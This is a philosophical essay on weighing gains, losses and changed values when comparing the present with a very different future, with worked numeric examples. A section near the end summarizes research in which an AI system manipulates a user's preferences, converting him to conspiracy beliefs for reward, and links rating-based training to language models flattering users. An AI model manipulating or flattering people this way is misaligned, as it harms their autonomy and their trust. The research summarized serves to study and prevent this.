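# How to judge a good but very different future by weighing its gains and losses

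## What is being weighed and how a verdict is reached

Value theory is the branch of philosophy that studies what makes one state of affairs better than another. One of its harder problems is comparing the present with a future that differs from it in almost every way. Such a future might be rich and peaceful, and its inhabitants might be glad to live in it. It might also lack things that people now care about a great deal, contain goods that nobody has yet had, and have inhabitants with different ideas of what matters. People can easily agree that it would be better in some respects and worse in others. The difficult question is whether anyone can say that it would be better or worse than the present overall.

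There are three kinds of change to weigh. Mathematics in the autumn of 2026 provides unusually clear examples, because it changed quickly and the people affected wrote about the change as it happened.

A lost good is something valuable in the present that a given future lacks or has less of. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson then wrote that he did not expect ever again to "prove a theorem because I'm actually needed to prove it". There are more theorems than before, and people can still prove them for pleasure, so the loss is only that of being needed. *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz grieves for a different loss, that of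 a quest shared across two thousand years. Archimedes predicted in a letter that later discoverers would add to his theorems, and Strogatz reads the letter as if it were addressed to him. Aaronson and Strogatz thus name different losses from the same event, and they might well value them differently.

A new good is something valuable in a given future that does not exist in the present. Thompson gives an example from the same upheaval: Shanmu Jin, a Chinese medical resident, used ChatGPT to solve Crouzeix's conjecture, which professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Relative to 2015, say, the ability to solve a research problem without a research career is a new good, though a mild one, since anybody in 2015 could have imagined it. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, raises a stranger possibility, that more complex and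 more interconnected minds could have experiences far better than any that human brains support. Such experiences are harder to weigh because we have trouble imagining them.

Changed values are differences between what people prize now and what the inhabitants of a future prize. For example, Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) records that 4% of American adults approved of marriage between Black and White people in 1958, and 94% in 2021. Part of that rise must come from younger generations replacing older ones, but not all of it. Americans aged 50 and over in 2021 had been at least 20 in 1991, when approval was no higher than 64% in any age group. By 2021, 91% of them approved. Unless opponents died at much higher rates than supporters, many people changed their minds, so the people who hold the new values can include some who once held the old ones.

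It can be hard to tell whether values have changed. Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, notes that a few years ago many mathematicians would have agreed that the biggest prizes go to whoever proves the hardest theorems. Now that AI proves hard theorems, mathematicians say the prizes reward understanding. Cynics call this moving the goalposts. Xena disagrees, arguing that experts have known for decades that prize-winning results bring new understanding along with the theorem. If the cynics are right, the profession's values changed under pressure; otherwise, the values stayed the same and mathematicians just had no earlier reason to spell them out.

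### Why a better world might be unwelcome

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, argues in *Eutopia is Scary* (2009) that we shouldn't judge a strange future by how we imagine we would feel on arriving in it. He begins with Benjamin Franklin dropped into the early twenty-first century. Franklin was clever and forward-looking, and he would probably agree that life had improved, but Yudkowsky thinks he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. By the same reasoning, a future that went well "would discomfort us because it is better", not because of some hidden flaw.

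People find this hard to believe partly because they look back on history from the present. Yudkowsky's earlier post *Why is the Future So Absurd?* (2007) attributes the error to hindsight, which makes the past look like a series of steps away from absurdity and towards today's normal conditions. Nobody who lived through those steps saw them that way. Imagined utopias have a related fault, described in Yudkowsky's *Building Weirdtopia* (2009). Both utopias and dystopias confirm readers' existing moral opinions, since readers want to live in one, dread the other, and feel vindicated either way.

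Yudkowsky tried to break the habit by inventing a world and adding to it every arguably good idea that offended him. That world has no textbooks, and people think it rude to discuss science in public, just as it is rude to reveal the end of a film. Yudkowsky valued science as public knowledge, and he meant the idea to repel him. After a while he began to think that perhaps textbooks did take the fun out of science. This was a small change of values. He was not sure whether he had learned something or had simply been charmed, and it is hard for an outsider to tell. He describes the imagined world as so seductive that it took serious effort to resist.

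His warning against the opposite mistake gets less attention than his Franklin example. He calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" a non sequitur. He writes that most possible changes lead towards disorder, and that only a very few discomforts come from things getting better. *Building Weirdtopia* adds that not every moral sensibility people have is wrong.

A visitor's shock at a future society is weak evidence of whether its changes are improvements, as some invented figures show. Suppose that a society could undergo 1,000 large changes, of which 10 would be improvements, and that a visitor from the present would be shocked by all 10 and by 900 of the other 990. A change that shocks the visitor then has 10 chances in 910 of being an improvement, or about 1.1%, which is barely higher than the 1% for a change picked at random. The absence of shock is more informative in this example, because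 none of the 90 changes that leave the visitor calm is an improvement. But that result assumes that every improvement shocks, which is surely too strong, since an end to malaria would shock hardly anyone.

Feeling uneasy or delighted about a future is no substitute for weighing its gains and losses. Cold Takes' *visualizing utopia* observes that the less a description of an ideal society resembles the status quo, the more perfect and the more frightening it sounds.

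### The steps of a verdict

Weighing a future is different from forecasting it. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) complains that the question "What will happen to mathematics?" turns mathematicians into spectators, and he would rather they asked what they want to make happen. A verdict on a future is useful to people who have some say in whether it happens. To reach one, they have to make seven decisions, roughly in this order.

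1. Choose a standpoint, meaning the set of values from which to judge the outcome. It might be the values of people now, those of the future's inhabitants, or some other set. Most Americans of 1958 and most Americans of 2021 would have put opposite signs on the same change in marriage.
2. Value the losses. This requires saying exactly what disappears. Being needed to prove a theorem and belonging to a conversation with Archimedes are separate entries.
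3. Value the gains, including any that nobody has yet experienced and that nobody can therefore remember or describe from the inside.
4. Find a common scale. A gain can exceed a loss only if the two have a shared measure, and it is not clear that a friendship and a discovery do.
5. Combine the entries into one judgement. Addition is the usual rule, but there are others.
6. Count the lives. This covers how many there are and also which beings count. Forethought suggests that the suffering of farmed animals, tens of billions of them a year, may be enough to cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. If so, Franklin's hosts could not take it for granted that they had a better world to show him.
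7. Allow for doubt about the method. A careful judge may be unsure of any of the earlier choices, and a verdict that survives a change in them deserves more confidence than one that flips.

The order matters because later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. How bad a loss is, for instance, depends on whose values we use to judge it. In ordinary conversation, people take most of the steps at once without noticing. Someone who says that a future must be better because everybody in it is happy has picked a standpoint, chosen happiness as the scale, and given no weight to any other loss.

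### Aggregation, value functions and separability

The technical name for step five is aggregation, which means combining many separate gains and losses into one overall judgement. In *The value of living longer*, John Broome describes aggregating a country's wellbeing by taking how well off each person is at each time and putting these quantities together to determine how good the whole distribution is. Broome adds that in practice people mostly want to know which of two distributions is better, and by how much. This makes the task a little easier, because nobody has to know how good the present is in absolute terms to rank a future above or below it.

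A value function V gives each outcome a number, such that outcome X is better than outcome Y exactly when V(X) > V(Y) (Tarsney and Thomas 2020, *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*). This condition alone fixes only the order of the outcomes, so the size of the gaps between the numbers means nothing. For example, scores of 3, 2 and 1 rank three futures the same way as scores of 900, 2 and 1.

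Forethought uses gambles to give meaning to the gaps in value between futures. It assigns 0 to human extinction with no worthwhile successor, and 1 to the best feasible future, the one humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well. The value of any other future, F, is the probability p at which a guarantee of F is exactly as good as a gamble with chance p of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. If a 50–50 gamble is better than a guarantee of F, then F is worth less than 0.5, and the best feasible future is more than twice as good as F. The endpoints are a convention, like the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer. The method works only for moral views that can consistently rank every pair of prospects, and Forethought grants that some reasonable views cannot.

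Separability is the assumption that each part of an outcome adds the same value whatever the other parts are. It lets people compare two outcomes while ignoring whatever they have in common. Tarsney and Thomas state this formally for populations. If the same group Z exists either way, then X together with Z is better than Y together with Z exactly when X is better than Y. Any list of losses and gains relies on the same assumption, because it leaves out everything that stays the same. Without separability, leaving those things out can make the comparison wrong, because an unchanged part of life may alter what the changed parts are worth.

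Broome gives a case in which separability fails. Two countries each have exactly two people alive at every moment, all equally well off, but people in one country live twice as long as people in the other. Any single moment looks the same in both, so if a country's total value depended only on the separate value of each moment, the two would be equally good. Yet most people think the longer lives are better, and length is a feature of a whole life rather than of any one moment. A defender of separability can reply that length has no value beyond that of the good moments in a life. Broome considers this position possible but implausible.

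A case from mathematics is harder to judge. The number theorist Peter Scholze, whom Xena quotes, points out that one record-setting elliptic curve came with a geometric explanation, while two newer ones that broke the record came only with equations. "We didn't learn anything really," he said. Perhaps a result is worth less without an explanation, in which case separability fails for goods as it did for moments. Or perhaps the result is worth the same either way, and the missing explanation is a further loss to be listed separately. The second description preserves separability, and cases can often be redescribed in this way. Broome warns that such redescriptions need an independent justification, since anyone who already knows the total can split it into parts that add up.

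### A worked example with three goods

An example with invented figures combines these ideas. It has three goods, and the same number of people live in the present as in the future. Friendship exists in both periods, though the future has somewhat less of it. Craft, meaning skilled work by hand, disappears. This is a realistic loss, since Benchpeg's *Craft skills remain under threat with 20 new additions* lists cut crystal glass making and quilting in a frame among the British crafts at serious risk of dying out within a generation. Shared thought is the new good, a direct joining of minds that nobody in the present has experienced.

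| | Friendship | Craft | Shared thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount in the present | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Amount in the future | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Weight given by present people | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weight given by future people | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

The weights represent the change in values. Present people give craft and friendship equal weight, and shared thought half as much. Future people give friendship the same weight as present people do, but give craft little. The value function multiplies the amount of each good by its weight and adds the results. It therefore assumes that the goods can be measured on a common scale and that they are separable, meaning that the value each one contributes doesn't depend on the amounts of the others.

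With present weights, the future loses 2 points of friendship and 6 of craft but gains 6 of shared thought, so it scores 12 to the present's 14. With future weights, it loses 2 points of friendship and 1.5 of craft but gains 12 of shared thought, so it scores 18 to the present's 9.5. Both calculations use the same amounts of friendship, craft and shared thought, and differ only in the weights.

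## Whose values to use when values change

In the three-good example, each period is better when judged by its own values. Better information about the goods would not end the disagreement, so comparing the two periods requires a standpoint as well as the facts. Four obvious options are the values people hold now, the values they come to hold, a fixed standard independent of what anyone values, and a weighted mix.

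Philosophers have mostly discussed this question for individual lives. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Richard Pettigrew gives the examples of having a child and moving to a country with different values, both of which tend to change what a person cares about. He adds that whole societies face the same problem when they think about shaping the far future. Much of the reasoning about individuals also applies to societies, although the people who lose from a change in a society are often not the ones who gain from it.

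### Present values

One advantage of using present values is that we already have them. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella considers how likely rain is and how much they mind getting wet. Under standard decision theory, people should act on what they believe and want when they choose. In the three-good example, judging by present values gives the present a score of 14 and the future 12.

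*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) gives an example of the trouble with using only present values. If Erik pays an extra £50 this month, his pension scheme will send him to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but probably won't enjoy it then. If only his present taste for thrills counts, he should pay, which seems silly.

A defender of present values can reply that Erik wanted a ride at ninety only if he would enjoy it then. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist, 2007) describes some wants as conditional on their own persistence, meaning that the person wants the thing only if they will still want it when it comes. Ideals are different, because someone who wants to be honest in old age usually wants this even if they will have become dishonest by then and won't care. The distinction helps to sort complaints about the future. People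 who like hand-cut glass simply because they enjoy it have little reason to object to a world in which nobody would enjoy it, but those who believe that skilled handwork improves a life, whatever the person living it thinks, do have a complaint, and a change in taste doesn't answer it.

But ideals can lapse too. Pettigrew recalls Derek Parfit's example of a person who had always wanted to be a poet and then changed their mind. If the ambition was an ideal, the person's later life fails by their earlier values, however much they enjoy it. Yet hardly anyone would tell them to start writing poems for that reason. In Pettigrew's own version, Blandine longed for years to play in a band but now cares only about particle physics. On the same day, friends ask her to join their band and a university offers her a place to study physics. Most people would expect her to accept the university place.

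If Blandine may ignore what she used to want, people in the distant future can ask why they should defer to what people want now. Americans who disapproved of interracial marriage in 1958 would have counted its acceptance as a loss. Theirs were the "present values" of 1958, and the fact that people hold different values today is, by itself, a weak reason to judge future centuries by today's values.

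A change in someone's values can be good even when judged by the values they hold now. Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, values seriousness in everything and sees no point in joking, but he wishes he valued frivolity a little more. He expects that spending time with his friend Gail would change him in this way.

### Future values as they arise

If we don't use our own values to judge the future, the natural replacement seems to be the values of the people who will live in it. The verdict then depends on whether they judge only their own world or ours as well.

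Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, illustrates the difference with a marriage case. You know that if you marry, you will prefer being single, and that if you stay single, you will prefer being married. This could happen if marriage gave you perfectionist ideals that your own marriage did not meet, while single life left you with easier standards. One set of figures in Bykvist's 2007 paper fits this case. A positive number means you like a life, a negative number means you dislike it, and zero means you are indifferent.

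| | Attitude to being married | Attitude to being single |
|---|---|---|
| If you marry | −2 | 0 |
| If you stay single | 8 | 6 |

In each row you prefer the life you aren't leading, so comparing the numbers within a row can't settle which life to choose. Bykvist concludes that only your attitude to a life while you lead it counts toward how good that life is for you. That leaves −2 for marriage and 6 for staying single, so you should stay single. The 8 doesn't count because it is how you would rate marriage if you stayed single.

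In the three-good example, the rule keeps the 14 that present people give the present and the 18 that future people give the future. It drops the 12 that present people give the future and the 9.5 that future people give the present, which are opinions about lives they don't lead. The future then scores 4 points higher than the present, compared with 8.5 points higher when future people judge both periods.

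Judging each life only by the values held in that life also avoids circular reasoning. Bykvist describes a philosopher who must choose between a teaching post in Oxford and life as a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will come to prefer whichever life they choose. If both lives are judged by the values the philosopher ends up with, whichever life they choose will come out better. The philosopher would then have to know what they were going to choose before they could work out what to choose.

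Bykvist himself points out a drawback of the rule. If the −2 and 0 in the top row were changed to 0 and −2, you would prefer marriage whether or not you married. But you would be indifferent to your marriage if you married and fond of your single life if you stayed single, so the rule would still favour staying single. The rule can therefore favour a life that is worse by both sets of values. Applied to societies, it could rank a contented future above the present even if everyone in both periods preferred the present.

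Bykvist accepts this because he thinks comparative preferences can leave out too much. Someone choosing between two lives might hate both equally (−20 each) if she led the first, and love both equally (20 each) if she led the second. She would be indifferent between them whichever she led, but it would be absurd to conclude that they are equally good for her, since she would detest one and love the other. McKerlie (2007), in *Comments on Krister Bykvist 'Prudence for Changing Selves'*, agrees with Bykvist's solution in its broadest form. According to Bykvist, the same comments defend the view that regret should count separately, as when a person is satisfied with their career but regrets never having written a book. Bykvist replies that the person's attitude to their life as a whole already reflects the regret.

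A more serious difficulty is that some choices cause the approval that later seems to justify them. In an example of Pettigrew's, Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, and if she waits three months there will be no such risk. She would much rather have the healthy child. But if she conceives now, she will most likely love the child she has more than any other she might have had, and be glad she didn't wait. Her gladness would be sincere, but it gives her no reason to conceive now. Policy has a similar problem. In a paper on nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any, Pettigrew discusses L. A. Paul and Sunstein's worry that a nudged person may approve afterwards only because the nudge changed their values.

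### Radical change and the person who changes

But approval after the fact is not always suspect. In *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change*, Hawkins (2019) asks when a change in several of a person's core values, or in something deeper such as personality, can be good for that person.

Hawkins's favourable case is Sharon, a talented painter with recurrent major depression. Sharon has come to see the depression as something she must endure to be creative, and is even a little proud of it. A medication would end it, but also change her personality enough that she would give up painting. She would find other work just as fulfilling, do more of it, and keep the close relationships that her illness now wrecks. She doesn't want any of this now. Hawkins thinks the change would be good for her anyway, and expects most readers to agree.

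Hawkins favours the future-based reasons view, on which the best choice for a person is the one that leads to the most future welfare for them, whatever they want now. On this view, taking the medication is best for Sharon. Chloe's life is already going fairly well when a scientist offers her "the magnificent alteration", which would erase her memories, beliefs and values and retune her personality for maximum wellbeing. If the scientist is right about the benefits, the view implies that accepting is best for Chloe too, and Hawkins, like most people, recoils from that conclusion.

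Hawkins argues that the happy person afterwards would still be Chloe. She uses a thought experiment by Bernard Williams, in which captors tell you that they will wipe your mind, fill it with false memories and then torture whoever is left. It still makes sense to fear the torture, which suggests that you would be there to suffer it, though Hawkins grants that this is contested. One could also say that Chloe would survive but have a new self, in the sense of a new character. But theories of the self are vague about how much change makes a self new, and some might count the medicated Sharon as new too. A theory that did so would not solve the problem, because it would protect Chloe only by forbidding Sharon's treatment as well.

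Hawkins suggests looking at transition costs. After a radical change, a person may need new friends, new projects and perhaps a new career, which take years to build, and the old ones are already gone. The later life has to be good enough to make up for that gap and still make the change better than every less drastic alternative. Sharon is young and her present life keeps undermining itself, so the change is worth it for her. Chloe already has a decent life, and Hawkins thinks a change as drastic as hers would very rarely be worth it in practice. This doesn't show that the change would be wrong if it were worth it, and Hawkins doesn't claim to have solved the problem entirely.

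The three-good example can include a transition. If the scores are yearly, and craft disappears and friendship falls to 6 some time before shared thought arrives, the years in between score 6 by either set of weights, which is 8 below the present. The years afterwards are worth 18 to the people living in them, 4 more than the present is worth to people now, so it takes two of those years to make up for each year of transition. On these figures, a long transition could be worthwhile for a society that expects to last for millennia. But Sharon herself benefits from her bad years, whereas the people who live through a society's transition may die before the gains begin.

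### The trouble with measuring welfare by preferences

Hawkins gives no weight to Sharon's wish not to change, though many people would want to give it some. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve argues that a measure of welfare based on preferences cannot properly give weight to such a wish. He wants a public standard that respects each person's view of their own good without endorsing any view as superior.

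He first separates two kinds of preference. A person's limited preferences rank situations while their values stay the same. Their extended preferences rank combinations of a situation and a set of values, so they include views about what sort of person to be. Changes in limited preferences alone cause little difficulty. If a woman who cares only about pleasure stops liking fish and starts liking steak, she still ranks meals by the pleasure they bring, and we can use that ranking to assess her dinners before and after the change. A future whose people merely have different tastes is no harder to judge.

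The serious problem arises when extended preferences change. Paul is a struggling artist who could become a successful banker and acquire a banker's values, without being coerced or deceived. Voorhoeve scores each combination of a life and values from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and sets the scores in between by asking about gambles, much as Forethought does for futures. As an artist, Paul rates his present life at 0.8 and the life of a successful banker with a banker's values at 0.3. As a banker, he would rate that same combination at 1.

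If the measure uses whatever preferences Paul has in each situation, as Bykvist's rule does, going into banking raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1. On this measure, anything that helps him remain an artist is worth less to him than something that would turn him into an easily satisfied banker. His wish to shape his own values counts only if it leaves him more satisfied.

Now suppose we measure Paul's welfare by the artist's preferences throughout. We then respect that wish, and banking lowers his welfare from 0.8 to 0.3. But once Paul is a banker, we would count a chance to turn him back into an artist as a benefit, based on values he no longer holds, although he would regard it as a disaster.

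Averaging Paul's old and new preferences doesn't solve the problem. Voorhoeve considers weighting each set by how long Paul holds it. If he was an artist for thirty years and has been a banker for ten, this weighting implies that evening classes to revive his taste for art would improve his welfare, even if he saw no value in taking them.

### A fixed standard

Voorhoeve's remedy is a list of goods and conditions that people with different values can all recognise as important. It includes developing one's capacities, life with family and friends, satisfying work, success in one's main endeavours, health, leisure and wealth. Because of cases like Paul's, it also includes whatever generally enables people to keep or develop the values they want to have. The usual objection is that using such a list doesn't fully respect each person's own view of the good. This objection is much weaker if no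 preference measure can do that either.

The list still needs weights. In the three-good example, present and future people agree on the weight of friendship but differ on craft (1 or 0.25) and shared thought (0.5 or 1). The future scores higher in three of the four possible combinations, and lower only when craft gets its higher weight and shared thought its lower one. The choice of goods also affects the result. A list drawn up now might omit shared thought, since nobody has experienced it, and the future would then score 6 against at least 9.5 for the present. Any standard based on existing conceptions of a good life risks leaving out new goods in this way.

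Another way to get a fixed standard is to ask what people would want if they were fully informed and reasoned well. Bykvist doubts that the answers would converge. What an informed person wants depends on their character, and someone who holds marriage sacred need not change their mind on learning that they won't enjoy being married. One could make the answers agree by defining ideal desires as desires for whatever is objectively desirable, but then the desires would add nothing to the standard, and somebody would still have to say what is objectively desirable. A correct standard, if there is one, would settle whose values to use, but people who disagree about values will tend to disagree about the standard for the same reasons.

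### A weighted mix

Someone who sees merit in both the present and the future standpoint might combine them. The simplest way is to give the future standpoint weight w and the present standpoint weight 1 − w, and use the same weights for both periods.

- The future scores 12(1 − w) + 18w, which comes to 12 + 6w.
- The present scores 14(1 − w) + 9.5w, which comes to 14 − 4.5w.

These are equal when 10.5w = 2, so the future scores higher once its standpoint gets more than about 19% of the weight. A share this small is enough because present people prefer the present by only 2 points, while future people prefer the future by 8.5.

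Pettigrew has worked out a theory of this kind for individuals. He treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, with the present self choosing on behalf of them all. If a life would take a certain course s, its overall utility is the weighted average

U(s) = α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s),

where Uᵢ(s) is the utility that the self at time i gives to that course, and the weights α lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. An option that could turn out in several ways gets the average of their utilities, weighted by how probable the person now thinks each one is. Beliefs need no such pooling, in his view, because a rational person's present beliefs already take account of what they know about their other beliefs. Wants don't work like that.

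Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who could become a police officer or a conservation officer. She now gives the police job a utility of 3 and the conservation job 5. If she joined the police, she would come to value conformity more and would give the police job 10. If we ignore her past selves and give her present self a weight of α and her future self 1 − α, the police job scores 3α + 10(1 − α). The conservation job scores 5, since it would leave her values as they are. She should therefore join the police if α is below 5/7, which means that her future self has to get more than about 29% of the weight. As a police officer she would give the conservation job only 1, but that figure isn't counted, because Pettigrew counts only the selves who exist on a given course of life. This fits Bykvist's lesson.

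This matters for the 19%, because the simple mix counted what future people think of a present they don't live in. If society stays as it is and its later members keep present values, Pettigrew's method gives the present a score of 14 regardless of the weights. The future scores 12 + 6w, where w is the weight given to its standpoint, so it beats the present only if w is more than a third.

Both thresholds assume that a point is worth the same for present and future people. The gamble method doesn't fix the zero or the unit of each person's scale, and averaging two selves' scores on different scales makes no more sense than averaging Celsius and Fahrenheit readings. If a future person's point were worth only half a present person's, the 19% would become 32%. One proposal, the zero-one rule, gives everyone's worst outcome a score of 0 and their best a score of 1. If the present and the future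 were the only two outcomes, this would make the threshold exactly 50%. Voorhoeve's figures for Paul also assume this rule. Pettigrew objects with the example of Michael, who keeps imagining more horrifying possibilities. Each time his worst outcome gets worse, the rule raises the score of his ordinary days, although he likes them no better.

The economist John Harsanyi suggested using empathy instead. One person imagines being each of the others in various situations and ranks the results. Pettigrew doubts this works for selves that differ greatly. He isn't sure he could judge, before becoming a parent, whether losing his job now would be worse than being a parent whose child had lost a job. It would be even harder to imagine being someone whose mind was directly joined to another person's. Pettigrew thinks a rule related to the zero-one rule can solve the problem for the selves of one person,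 but that would not show that it works for societies centuries apart.

Susanne Burri, in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022), also objects that the strictly rational part of the theory requires only that the weights add up to one. She uses Pettigrew's case of Fernando, who wants to commit now to giving a tenth of his pension to effective charities, but knows that in retirement he will prefer to spend that money on portraits of himself and his pets. Depending on the weights, the theory can support either choice. Pettigrew offers the less binding advice to give more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to the present one, which favours the charities. But Burri invents Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer the charities later, and in her case the same advice favours the portraits. Burri thinks one could reasonably give more weight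 to the morally better preference. The theory allows this but doesn't supply the moral judgement, and she adds that no work in decision theory can do much better.

Her point is stronger when the future is very different. Weighting by closeness gives the least say to the people who have changed most, so a sufficiently transformed society could get less than 19% however happy it was. Weighting by time favours the future instead, giving it 20%, enough to win under the simple mix, even if its values lasted only a quarter as long as present ones. Each rule for setting the weights largely settles the verdict before anyone has looked at the goods.

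### When the chooser can also change the values

So far the chooser has only had to pick an outcome. An agent whose success depends on satisfying people has another option, which is to turn them into people who are easier to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this option formally for AI systems. Developers usually train such a system to maximise a single, fixed reward function that stands in for what people want. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a dynamic-reward model, which has five parts:

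- S, the possible states of the world.
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person, which cover anything that affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A, the actions open to the AI.
- T, a rule that gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given the current states and the AI's action.
- R_θ, a separate reward function for each cognitive state θ, which scores every step as the person would score it in that state.

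Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy, or rule for choosing actions, is best by all the reward functions the person could come to have. The model then has no correct answer until somebody decides which reward functions count.

In the paper's central example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first exposure at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later exposure at +100. If the system judges every step by Bob's values at that step, n exposures are worth −100 + 100(n − 1). If doing nothing scores zero, one exposure is a loss, two break even, and from the third onwards the system does best by converting Bob and keeping him converted. By his original values, every exposure is bad and the best policy is to leave him alone.

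Most people will side with the original Bob. But Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence look desirable. Sharon's medication is an example, since she dreads it beforehand and is glad of it at every step afterwards. A formula based only on the numbers cannot rate Sharon's treatment as good and Bob's conversion as bad. The difference must lie in how the change comes about or in what the person comes to value.

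Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give an AI system. One of their test cases adapts Parfit's example of the poet. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if the AI encouraged him to become one, he would come to dislike the life and rate it at −10 per step.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | The system converts Bob if it has three or more steps |
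| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to every step | It converts Bob even with a single step, since his first objection no longer counts |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It keeps a Bob who starts as a conspiracy theorist that way for good, and keeps Derek at a life he has come to dislike |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | It can't help people improve on the values they would have had anyway, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
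| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, provided their values develop as they would have without the AI | In most of the examples, the only permitted policy is to do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the current step, ignoring later ones | It serves clickbait, which pleases at once and destroys trust later, and it can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One chosen in advance as correct | Someone has to make the choice, and pursuing it can still push the person away from those very values |
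| ParetoUD | All of them, each with a veto | Often only doing nothing escapes a veto |

ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. It permits a policy only if the policy scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. It then selects a permitted policy for which any permitted alternative that scores higher under one of these reward functions scores lower under another. Conversion is worse than doing nothing by Bob's original values, so ParetoUD rules it out and nothing happens to him. In the three-good example, present people rate the future 2 points below the present, so ParetoUD would rule that future out even if future people rated it a thousand points above.

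Several of these objectives resemble training methods already in use. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to optimizing real-time reward. Language models trained on people's ratings of their finished answers are closer to optimizing final reward, and Carroll and colleagues suggest this may help explain why such models flatter their users.

The real-time objective is the one closest to Bykvist's rule, so its behavior over a long future matters. Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of cases in which a person has two possible sets of values and can't go back after switching. They prove that if the long-run average reward after the switch is higher than any the system could achieve without it, then over a long enough period every best policy makes the switch, however much reward is lost at first. Bykvist can object that his theory counts only rational and autonomous desires,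 and that Bob's may not qualify. But to rule out the conversion on those grounds, he has to say which changes of values leave people's desires autonomous.

Carroll and colleagues expect designers to face a trade-off between taking only actions that are acceptable under every set of values, which favours inaction, and making contestable judgements about which kinds of influence to allow. They suggest that the model could easily be extended to societies by replacing one person's changing preferences with a group's. A government or AI system that could shape the values of later generations would then be in the same position as the system that chooses what to show Bob.

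## When a change of values is a loss

In the three-good example, future people give craft a quarter of the weight that present people do. The disappearance of craft is a loss in this example, but the example doesn't settle whether people caring less about craft is a further loss, a gain, or something that needn't be counted separately.

### The 2010 exchange

In 2010, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel responded to what he called the "Scary Idea" of the Singularity Institute, a research group. The idea was that building advanced AI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. Part of the case for it was that even an AI with roughly human values would soon diverge from them. Goertzel doubted that human values were so fragile. They have evolved and already take many forms, and he thought them "fairly robust".

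The economist Robin Hanson (2010), in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, thought that uncontrolled evolution in a competitive world would inevitably produce descendants who have different values from ours and behave in ways we dislike. He still called this "ok (if not ideal)", since our values also differ from our ancestors'. He thought that trying to prevent it with a world government any time soon would be riskier than letting it happen.

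Vladimir Nesov replied that the difficulty of avoiding a loss has no bearing on how bad it is. People who believe that death is unavoidable often persuade themselves that it is desirable, and he thought people were doing the same with changes of values. If later agents have different values, they won't steer the future by ours, and it will be far worse by our values than it could have been. A gradual change is easier to accept than a sudden one, but it can lead to the same values.

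Hanson conceded with the phrase "if not ideal" that something is lost, and Nesov conceded that the loss might be unavoidable. They disagreed mainly about its size. Our ancestors' example does little to settle how large the loss is. We are glad their values didn't last, but we are judging by the values that replaced them. An ancestor who foresaw the change could consistently have called it a loss.

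Nesov was comparing the future we get with one we might have had. We can show the difference by extending the three-good example. Craft and shared thought both take time, so suppose that future people could keep craft at 6 by accepting 7 units of shared thought instead of 12.

| | Future that keeps craft | Future that drops craft |
|---|---|---|
| Friendship, craft, shared thought | 6, 6, 7 | 6, 0, 12 |
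| Score by present weights | 15.5 | 12 |
| Score by future weights | 14.5 | 18 |

People with present weights would keep craft, but people with future weights would drop it. By present weights, this change of values therefore lowers the future's score by 3.5 points, enough to drop it below the present's score of 14. By future weights, the same change raises the future's score by 3.5 points.

These points shouldn't have a separate entry in the tally, because the scores of 12 and 18 already include their effect and a separate entry would count the same loss twice. Someone who thinks caring about craft is good in itself, even if it never leads anyone to make anything, could still add an entry for the caring.

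One objection to Nesov is that our values include a wish for later people to learn and revise their values. Someone who expects to live another fifty years usually wants her older self to decide based on what she has seen by then, and she may want the same for her descendants. Nesov told one critic that people who learn more can look back and see how an earlier choice could have been improved, but he thought it very difficult to arrange for a change of values to be good. A wish to learn is a reason to accept changes that come from learning, but not those caused by fashion, pressure or competition, and Hanson expected competition to drive the change. So the objection refutes the claim that every change of values is a loss, but it does much less to defend value drift, meaning change that doesn't result from better reasons or information.

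### Basic aims and new information

Many medieval Christians condemned lending at interest. Some of them might have changed their minds on seeing a mortgage help a young family buy a house. If they had cared all along about protecting the poor, only their beliefs about loans would have changed. Their basic aim, which they wanted for its own sake and not as a means to something else, would have stayed the same. We have reason to trust a future whose inhabitants share our basic aims but know more, even where its customs look wrong to us.

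The AI researcher Katja Grace drew this distinction in a later debate with Hanson, which the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Grace suggested that what people value as a means to other things changes a great deal, while core values such as experiencing happiness have changed much less. She enjoys broccoli and wouldn't mind coming to enjoy some other food instead, but she would mind no longer caring whether she had food she liked.

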